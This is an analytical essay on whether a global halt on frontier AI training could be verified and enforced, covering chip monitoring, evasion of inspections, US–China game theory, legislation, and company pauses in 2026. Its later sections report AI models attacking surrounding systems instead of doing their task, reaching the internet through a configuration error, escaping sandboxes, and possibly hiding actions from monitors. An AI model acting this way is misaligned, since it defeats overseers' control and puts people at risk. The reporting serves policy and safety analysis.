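One way is to limit the speed of the cables between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange large numbers of corrections to the model, while a chip answering questions mostly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could run a model for customers, but the groups could not efficiently train one together. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to anyone's code, and the method would need only small changes to existing equipment.

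However, slow cables would not enforce a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, because one isolated group of 128 chips could reach it in about seven and a half months. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference, since the model spends much of its training attempting tasks, which is inference. The method also depends on training needing fast links, and researchers are working to reduce that need.

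Inspectors could also check the jobs that a data centre runs. The operator would log every job, and inspectors would repeat a random sample on other computers to see whether the results matched. The operator would then have to show that any chip time the log didn't explain was too short for a forbidden run. This would be hard for a large data centre, because 100,000 chips can complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in only seven hours, and an operator could split those hours into short sessions over a year. The log would have to account for all but a few hours of the data centre's time that year.

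Both sides would also have to trust the computers that repeat the jobs, because those computers would handle company and perhaps state secrets. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", and most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development. Simpler measurements, such as a chip's power use, are less intrusive but probably easy for a determined government to fake. If nothing else gave enough assurance, the draft treaty would have operators switch off the chips and inspectors confirm they stayed off. That would work today, but it would end the ordinary use of AI that the treaty is meant to protect.

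### Training spread over many sites

A developer could link many small clusters over the internet instead of using one large enough to detect. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in six months takes about 160 chips. Ten sites with 16 chips each would provide that many, and the developer could add more sites to make up for time lost to slow connections.

The draft treaty does forbid this. It counts chips as a single cluster if they work on the same job, wherever they are, or if the links between them exceed 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than a normal internet connection. But an inspector who found one of the ten sites would see a legal number of chips.

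*The Closing Window* warns that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing more efficient ways to train over slow connections. It cites a 2026 project that pretrained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. Large models need a lot of memory, so governments could limit the memory at unmonitored sites, and the draft's 16-chip limit already includes such a cap. They could also ask internet providers to look for the regular bursts of data that training produces, though a skilled operator might disguise them. The remaining option is to monitor smaller clusters, which would require more inspections and intrude more on ordinary research.

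### Secret government projects

Unlike a company, a government can put chips in a military base, deny aircraft permission to fly over it, and stockpile hardware before an agreement begins. Even an honest government would have trouble proving that it had no secret training project. If all of the roughly one million unaccounted-for chips belonged to one secret programme, they could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in six months, 12 times the total used to train Grok 4. Public records don't rule this out, but it is extremely unlikely because the chips are probably spread among many owners.

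The draft treaty would forbid countries from interfering with one another's satellites or hiding sites from them. The United States and China would each check the other independently, using their own intelligence services and everything the inspectors learned. The treaty would also allow lighter inspections at sensitive sites, with less access for foreigners and more automatic equipment. Armed forces would probably insist on this, even though a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden run at a military site.

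People may be the best source of information about secret data centres, which need builders, cooling engineers, suppliers and researchers, any of whom might talk. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective, and note that both have strong precedents. The draft would forbid retaliation, cancel secrecy contracts that stop people from reporting a breach, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. *The Closing Window* adds that few researchers can advance the frontier, so foreign governments might notice if several disappeared into secret work.

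This would be less likely to expose a small project with carefully vetted staff, especially in a country that punishes leaks severely. The methods available today would probably catch a company that tried to train a frontier-sized model in secret. They would also make secret training risky for a government, but they could not assure its rivals that no such training was happening.

### How governments could lose the ability to check

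*The Closing Window* lists 15 developments that could make it much harder, or impossible, for governments to restrain AI, and assesses how easily each could be reversed.

| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued improvement in algorithms; new kinds of AI, or much heavier use of inference; a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of such a model; the release of AI that can run without people |
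| Difficult | Untracked existing chips; untracked chip production; training over many sites; failure of research restrictions; public dependence on AI; war or a less orderly balance of power |
| Possible | Ways to fool chip monitoring; lobbying by AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

The paper counts a model as catastrophically dangerous, even if it could not cause a disaster itself, if it could substantially help to build a disastrous successor or if someone could modify it to do so. Once such a model existed, inspectors would have to control its use, which would be harder than controlling its training. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single small cluster can run it. Its owner also could not prove that every copy was gone, because training routinely produces many copies and the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits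 on a portable drive.

Better algorithms would have a similar effect more gradually. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that algorithms become between three and 60 times more efficient each year. Sixteen chips can perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year. After about 18 months of progress at the lowest rate, or five months at the highest, that many operations could train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today.

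The paper doesn't say when control of any of this would be lost. It argues that there are no clear "points of no return", because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or can tell, before training a model, what it will be able to do. This makes the warning hard to test, since no particular year would prove it wrong. But some of the trends are visible. For example, in May 2026 the United States cleared ten Chinese firms to buy Nvidia's H200 chips.

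*The Closing Window* recommends inexpensive steps governments could take before deciding on a halt. They could require that the next generation of AI chips work only if they securely report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. Inspectors would still have to find older chips, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that new chips would take more than a year to make up a large share of the world's computing power.

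## Would governments agree to a halt and enforce it?

A halt would depend most on the governments of the United States and China, whose companies train nearly all frontier models. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put these two countries in charge of enforcement. Each would have to decide that stopping together is better than trying to win the AI race.

### The choice facing the two governments

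Suppose two governments must each choose between halting and racing without knowing what the other will do, and each scores the result out of 100. Being first to build a superintelligence that obeys its makers scores 100. Coming second scores 20, because the winner could dominate the loser. If both halt, each scores 70. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each scores 60 on average.

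These numbers are invented. The first table assumes that nobody loses control of the technology, and the American score comes first in each pair.

| Winning is worth most | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US halts** | 70, 70 | 20, 100 |
| **US races** | 100, 20 | 60, 60 |

The United States scores higher by racing than by halting, whether China halts (100 against 70) or races (60 against 20). The same is true for China, so both race and score 60, although both would score 70 if they both halted. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and President Trump talks about AI as if he were in one. He told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

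Now suppose both governments believe that a superintelligence built in a race has a 90% chance of killing everyone, whoever builds it. Extinction scores 0, so the score for every outcome that involves racing falls to a tenth of what it was.

| Both expect to lose control | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US halts** | 70, 70 | 2, 10 |
| **US races** | 10, 2 | 6, 6 |

If China halts, the United States now does far better by halting too. But if China races, the United States does slightly better by racing, because it would rather have a small chance of winning than a small chance of surviving as the loser. So it is stable for both countries to halt or for both to race, as in the stag hunt that Carlsmith describes. Which outcome happens depends on whether each country trusts the other to halt.

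The scores also show how much trust is enough. Let *s* be the chance that humanity survives a race and *q* the chance that the other country halts. Halting is worth 70*q* + 20*s*(1 − *q*) on average, and racing is worth 100*sq* + 60*s*(1 − *q*). Halting is the better choice when

*q* > 40*s* ÷ (70 − 60*s*)

| Believed risk of extinction from a race | How sure a government must be that its rival will halt |
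|---|---|
| 10% | No level of confidence is enough |
| 30% | Completely sure |
| 40% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 23% |
| 90% | 6% |

A government that accepted the typical AI researcher's estimate of a 10% risk would race even if it were certain its rival had stopped. A government that accepted Irving's estimate of 50% would halt if it thought its rival was more likely than not to halt too. The choice also depends on how much a government likes the world as it is. If a joint halt scored 90 instead of 70, a government would prefer it to winning the race once the risk passed 10%.

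Both sides have to be badly frightened to agree to a halt, so distrust can block an agreement even when one side is. If Washington put the risk at 90% and Beijing put it at 10%, Beijing would race, and Washington would then have a slight reason to race as well. Neither can easily convince the other by talking, since a country that wanted to win would also tell its rival that AI was too dangerous to build. Trump already sees calls for a slowdown as attempts to hold the US back. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he said in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

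The tables don't account for governments changing their minds, which makes cooperation easier. A country that discovers cheating early can start racing again before it has lost. If that raised the score for being cheated from 20 to 50 (before allowing for extinction), a government that put the risk at 50% would need to be only 20% sure that its rival would comply. Inspections that cannot rule out a secret project may therefore be good enough, as long as they uncover a large one quickly.

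### If the United States stopped alone

An American president could, with the support of Congress, order a halt at home without waiting for China. How much time this would gain depends mostly on how far ahead the United States is. Trump told reporters in September that the lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added that some people say two, but he gave no measurement. Scher and colleagues guessed six months. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023.

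Public test scores may understate the gap between American and Chinese models, because American companies use some of their best models internally for months before releasing them. Chinese developers have also made much of their progress by studying American methods and training on the answers of American models. They would lose that help if American models stopped improving.

Chips are China's biggest obstacle to catching up. Chinese owners hold only about 5% of the world's frontier AI chips, not counting smuggled ones. An American halt would buy more time if Washington kept its export controls. Washington tightened them on 16 November by restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. But a halt would leave American chip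 companies with fewer customers at home and a stronger reason to lobby for sales abroad.

Models that anyone can download would help China too. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Amazon unveiled Ergo, an open model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December. A halt on training would not recall such a model, and Chinese developers could improve it. They could also hire American researchers who wanted to continue their work.

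If China kept its present pace, an American halt would delay the first superintelligence by about the length of the American lead, or six to 18 months. If catching up took twice as long, as it does in Gan's model, the delay would be one to three years. Yudkowsky thinks the safety work could take 30 years, ten times the longest of these delays.

The United States could also stop for less time than its lead over China. If it led by 18 months, it could stop for a year and still be six months ahead. But if it led by only seven months and China kept its pace, a year's stop would leave it five months behind. Nobody knows the lead accurately enough to plan a long stop around it.

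The best argument for the United States stopping alone is that it might persuade China to join. Beijing would have more reason to believe American warnings if the United States gave up something valuable because of them. The Soviet Union tried this in August 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed after about 18 months. An American halt could fail in the same way, and by then the United States would have lost much of its lead in AI.

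### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Neither the United States nor China has offered to halt large training runs. Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, and the two countries agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. On the day Xi returned to Beijing, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He had already told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

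Trump wants "super intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence" as the name for all AI, because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. His statement was therefore probably a defence of AI in general, and a US–China dialogue on "super intelligence" need not be about systems that far exceed human ability. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording".

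China's leaders are more willing to talk about international rules. In November 2025 Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which would set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The proposal contains no known commitment to stop training. When Amodei called for slower development in September, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, according to *AI Bill* (2026) in Stanisland Magazine, a music and culture magazine. Guo's response was cool, but it doesn't show whether China would slow down if the United States did.

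The autumn talks between the US and China have been about making their competition safer. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described plans for the two countries to exchange information on testing advanced models before release, keeping humans in control, and serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the channel for sharing information on incidents was working yet.

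Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xi asked for cooperation to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The leaders did not settle their dispute over chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes consultant George Chen, who thinks they may start with easier subjects such as farm trade to build trust. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

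None of these agreements limits training. The military one could prevent an accidental war, but it does nothing about a company that loses control of a model in its own data centre. The exchanges on testing could matter more in the long run. Both governments will want a joint halt only if they believe the danger is high, and each is more likely to believe test results it has seen and been able to question than warnings from a rival.

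Chips may be the hardest part of any negotiation. Chip controls are the most practical way to enforce a halt, but Beijing has so far experienced them as a way to hold China back. Chinese negotiators would want to know whether the United States was offering to stop its own companies or only asking China to accept permanent second place.

### The bills in Washington and London

Some legislators want to restrict AI much more than their governments do. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced one in the House of Commons. The American details below come mainly from The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* and the British ones from Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

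| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 23 September in the Senate (S. 5493), 24 September in the House (H.R. 10538) | 8 September, as a private member's bill |
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields, or could destroy or disempower humanity | AI that can seriously damage UK security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities |
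| What else it restricts | Pauses work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations; bans systems with "precursor" traits | Lets the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could help to build superintelligence |
| Action abroad | Seeks international agreements, supported by export controls | Seeks an international prohibition |
| Status | In committee in both houses | Second reading scheduled for 13 November; the government opposes it |

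The American bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Until then, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune any system above the threshold, or release one that was not yet public. Afterwards, they would need a federal charter and the department's approval for each release, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The pause does not depend on what China does, so the United States would stop alone while it set up the department.

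The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have already changed their definition of superintelligence. An early summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which some people would say today's models already do. The definition in their later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that exceeds human performance in most areas.

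The ban on precursors may still cover existing models. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, says the bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six listed traits. The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. The sponsors say in their own press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Casar has promised that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", but a court would have good reason to disagree if the text is as Reason describes it. People who recklessly break some of the rules could face up to 20 years in prison.

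Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, but the Los Angeles Times gave it little chance of passing a Republican Congress (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The Democrats then won both houses in November, and Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, wants it at the top of the agenda on the first day (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). Sanders repeated his demand for a pause in a Senate speech on 2 December.

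The election helps less than it seems to, because bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to start again. Trump could veto any new bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. His administration has ruled out requiring developers to get a licence before they release a model. Casar now talks about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he hopes some Republicans would support. That bill would address the most worrying use of existing models but leave most large training runs legal.

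Britain is even less likely to act soon. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, but the government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Private members' bills rarely become law without government support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said this one was unlikely to get much further than its second reading. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, and its leader, Miotti, accepts that a national ban is not enough. He wants the United States and its allies to seek agreements with other countries one at a time and to deter any that refuse.

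### What the public wants

Voters are much more cautious about AI than their governments, though poll results depend on the question asked. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, and 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and its figure combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban. The question also concerned a future kind of AI, so someone could support a delay or ban on it and still want next year's training runs to go ahead.

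In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred speed even if it meant fewer rules. But about four in five also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people evidently want both strict rules and an American lead, and a halt by the United States alone would force them to choose between the two.

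The closest polling on a halt is from 2023, after the letter calling for a six-month pause. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 51% of Americans supported a pause and 25% opposed it. YouGov polls with different wording found 58 to 61% support. All these polls predate the attack on Hugging Face, so support may well be higher now. The pollsters did not ask whether people would accept a long halt, foreign inspectors or the threat of war to enforce it.

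In November 2026, American communities voted on about 45 measures concerning data centres, and about 33 restrictive ones passed. Landes attributes these results mainly to concerns about electricity bills, noise and pressure on local infrastructure, so they are poor evidence of support for a halt. But they show that politicians can win votes by opposing the industry, which may matter more to a future halt than voters' views on superintelligence.

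### Sanctions, sabotage and force

A country that doesn't fear extinction might still keep to a halt if the penalty for breaking it were large enough. In the first table, winning scores 100 and a joint halt scores 70. Suppose a country that is caught racing scores 40, because other countries stop its project and cut off its trade. Cheating then scores below 70 on average if the chance of being caught and stopped is more than 50%. Good enforcement can therefore partly make up for a lack of shared fear.

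Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a coalition would first rely on rewards and trade restrictions. Members could keep using AI chips in monitored facilities, while countries outside the coalition would lose access to chips and the machines that make them. This would put great pressure on most countries, because hardly any can make advanced chips. If trade measures failed, the coalition could sabotage a dangerous project with cyberattacks, seize its chips and, as a last resort, destroy its hardware by military force.

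The same measures would be far weaker against the United States or China. Each has a huge economy and nuclear weapons, and the coalition would probably collapse if it sanctioned one of its two leaders. Their main reason to stay in the agreement would be knowing that if one left, the other would start racing again.

In the best-known defence of using force, a 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky called for airstrikes on large clusters built outside the agreement. He wrote that governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to run some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He was calling for action by governments under an international agreement, not for private violence.

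The usual objection to a strike is that it could start a nuclear war. Suppose a forbidden run has a 2% chance of killing all 8 billion people, or 160 million deaths on average, and bombing the data center has a 5% chance of starting a war that kills 2 billion, or 100 million on average. On those figures, the strike saves lives. But if the run's chance of causing extinction is 1%, it would kill 80 million on average, and the strike would kill more people than it saves.

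Nobody could know either percentage well enough to rely on this calculation. People who count future generations would accept a higher risk of war to prevent extinction, since survivors of a nuclear war could eventually rebuild. A government would also have to be sure that the building held a forbidden training run. The objection is overwhelming against a strike on China or the United States, but much weaker against one on a small country with no nuclear ally.

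Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to use such threats without a treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that no great power would let a rival build AI that could dominate it. It would spy on the project, then secretly sabotage it, then openly launch cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb its data centres or power stations. Since each country knows that the others can do this, none should dare to rush to build superintelligence. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction", and think something like it already exists.

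The scheme requires neither trust nor a shared fear of extinction, so it is easier to imagine in 2026 than a treaty. Under it, governments should tell each other in advance how they would escalate, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on timing. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim retaliates after it happens. A government trying to stop superintelligence would have to strike before the harm, with no clear sign that a rival had gone too far. It might wait too long, or attack a project that was years from being dangerous. Sabotage may also only delay a determined government. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret nuclear programme.

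The scheme would not produce a halt in any case, because it is meant only to stop one country from getting far ahead. Two rivals could keep improving their AI at the same pace without triggering it. If superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, as some people think, most of the danger would remain.

### Three precedents

In nuclear arms control, catching violations has been easier than stopping them. In 1992 international inspectors found evidence that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. Other governments spent years on threats, negotiations and offers of aid, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI halt would also be harder to agree on than that treaty. The treaty let the five countries with recognised nuclear arsenals keep them, so they had good reason to support limits on everyone else, whereas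 a halt would have to bind the countries leading in AI first.

The Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention shows how hard it is to prove a violation without a right to inspect. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Moscow admitted it only in 1992. Some Soviet officials had justified their programme by assuming that the Americans were cheating too. A frontier AI cluster is much easier to notice than a germ laboratory, at least until better algorithms let small clusters do the same work.

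The Asilomar pause is the most encouraging of the three. Biologists put off their recombinant DNA experiments for about seven months, until they agreed at the conference on how to resume. Competitors can evidently stop together if the stop is short and they can see how it will end. But most of those biologists worked in universities and depended on public grants, which gave governments an easy way to enforce the rules that followed. AI companies have their own money, and they have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars expecting that they would not have to stop.

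## Can action aimed at individual companies achieve as much?

A company's managers can decide to stop a training run without a treaty, an election or a foreign inspector. Campaigners who expect little from governments have therefore concentrated on a handful of companies, some of which have paused parts of their own work. But when a company pauses, its competitors can carry on.

### How long one company could delay the frontier

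Suppose the leading company is on course to build a dangerous model in January, and its closest rival would build a similar one in April. If the leader stops for good, the first dangerous model arrives in April, three months later. If the leader stops for six weeks, it arrives in mid-February. Stopping the leader therefore delays the first dangerous model by the length of the stop or by the company's lead, whichever is shorter. If only the second-place company stops, the first dangerous model still arrives in January.

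Dario Amodei gave an idea of the size of these leads in an essay of 30 November 2026. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Taking "a few months" as three gives these upper limits:

| Who stops for good | Longest delay to the frontier |
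|---|---|
| A company behind the leader | None |
| The leading company | 3 months |
| Every American frontier company | 6 to 12 months |
| Every developer in the world | As long as the halt lasts |

Three months is less than 1% of the 30 years that Yudkowsky thinks the safety work could take.

When a leading company stops, a competitor also takes the lead. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, used this to explain why Anthropic won't stop alone. Suppose AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only about 60% if a competitor does. Stopping would then double the risk from 20% to 40%. But suppose Anthropic's example might also lead to a general halt, which would cut the risk to 5%. Anthropic's stop would make people safer overall only if the chance of a general halt were above 57%.

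Dearnaley was guessing at how Anthropic's managers think, and any company has an interest in believing that its rivals are more dangerous. If every company's AI would be equally deadly, as Yudkowsky believes, one company could stop building it without adding any risk, and even a tiny chance that this would lead to a general halt would justify stopping.

### How rivals might respond

The three-month figure assumes that rivals carry on as before, but they might slow down too. Amodei founded his company partly in the hope that others would copy its better habits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top". He means showing that a careful practice is possible and then using competition to spread it, rather than building safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind.

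Amodei gives recruitment as an example. When a researcher joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

The Race to the Top may well work for safety tests or published research, which rivals can copy without giving up much. It is much less likely to work for a long halt, because rivals that kept training would gain ground and customers. Amodei also admits that a company has more influence on others if it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field. He doesn't propose the strategy as a way to bring about a halt, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable".

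Rivals could also speed up, and the effect of extra computing power is the easiest to estimate. At the end of 2025 Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, and the other four leading developers were using about 4.9 million between them. If Anthropic stopped research and training, this freed half its chips, and the other four rented them, they would have about 12% more computing power. The computation in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year, so that increase equals nearly four weeks of growth and would shorten the three-month delay to about two months.

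If one leading company halted its large training runs alone, some of its customers would leave for companies with newer models, and researchers who wanted to keep building frontier models would move there too. But the remaining companies would have one fewer leader to learn from.

Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting, according to the software blog Tech Trenches.

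Stopping one company could have its largest effect on governments. If the leading company's stop had a 5% chance of persuading them to impose a ten-year worldwide halt, it would add six months of delay on average, twice the direct effect. The 5% is invented, and a company might lose its influence over governments once it no longer built the best models. But the example shows that the case for stopping one company depends mainly on what others do next.

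### Promises to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise of a conditional pause in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. It committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own safety policies within a year, which is some evidence for the Race to the Top.

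Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defended such policies in 2023. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if companies built advanced AI soon and in the usual way. If everyone had shared his views, he would have wanted the world to stop building larger models, better algorithms and more AI chips. Since they didn't, he feared that campaigning for a pause might lead to a partial one that backfired.

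A promise to stop if a specified danger appears could attract wider support, because people who thought the danger was distant or small could still agree to it. By agreeing, they would accept that a pause is sometimes right. Karnofsky hoped governments would treat the companies' policies as a minimum and go further. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest, through her, in Anthropic and OpenAI.

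Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe thought the policies were doing harm. They wanted all progress towards general AI to stop, and complained that the policies made it look as if there were an acceptable way to continue. They also complained that Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as the extreme end of an extreme position. They believed many safety researchers privately favoured stopping but publicly praised the policies, and they called this lying.

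One reader replied that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15. That answers the charge of lying, but not the complaint that the compromise had made the larger demand harder to win. Another reader pointed out that Anthropic judged for itself when it had reached a danger level, and that Amazon had just promised it $4 billion. A company in that position has a strong reason to decide that it hasn't reached that level yet.

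Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026, citing what happens if one developer pauses to add safety measures while others do not. This is the substitution argument again. The promise had no visible effect on training while it lasted. Axios thought OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 could be the first time a frontier laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability.

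Anthropic and OpenAI both now say a real slowdown needs more than one participant. In June 2026 Anthropic said the world would benefit from having the option of a temporary pause, and that it would help develop the means for a credible one. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not "private companies acting alone", should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI has since promised to slow or stop work on any system it finds it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but the company itself decides when a system meets that description, as Anthropic did under its old policy.

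### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, and Anthropic is now delaying its next pretraining run.

| | OpenAI, summer | OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Anthropic, November to January |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, until 28 August | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Pretraining of the next model, for at least six weeks |
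| What continued | Smaller training runs, tests and some other research | Break-out tests by AI agents | Product releases and work on security and alignment |
| Who could check | OpenAI alone, as far as the public knows | OpenAI alone for the dates; outside reviewers had seen some of its safeguards | Anthropic alone, though a false statement to investors would carry legal risk |
| Whether rivals slowed | Anthropic also paused some training, after incidents of its own | No sign of it; Anthropic released a new model on 22 September | None known by early December |

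OpenAI's summer pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might be very good at hacking. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let each kind of work resume once that work met stricter rules.

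OpenAI used the time to build a monitoring system that examines the activity inside a model at every token. If the system reports a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the inference being watched. A short pause can evidently produce useful safeguards. These ones protect against a model escaping or attacking someone during training, but they don't show how to give a superintelligence the right aims.

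On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the largest run had restarted. It also reported a test based on the Hugging Face attack, in which the older GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the surrounding computer systems 56% of the time instead of doing its assigned task, while Astra never attacked them. Less than three weeks later, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company paused again.

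During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it repaired the flaws and resumed training after 11 days. The public learned this only on 23 October, three weeks after training restarted.

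The independent groups METR and Redwood Research had examined OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its products' safeguards, but the groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

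Anthropic did not immediately follow OpenAI. In mid-August it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused training some unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, connects that pause to two incidents at Anthropic, one involving its Claude Mythos 5 model. Both companies slowed down that summer, but each was dealing with its own accidents, so their pauses are poor evidence that one company's restraint leads another to slow down.

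Anthropic's winter delay is different because no accident prompted it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei says the company wanted time to protect its model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, and that it would wait longer if necessary. If the computation used in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year, it grows by about a fifth in six weeks. Dearnaley suspects that Anthropic was able to accept the delay partly because OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn. If so, one company's stop can reduce the competitive disadvantage to the next company that stops, even if neither intends to set an example.

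But outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic gave up. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to their post-training, as it would have done anyway. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. The blog's author still believes Anthropic postponed something, because the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, mentioned a delay of "more than a month". Meanwhile, the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

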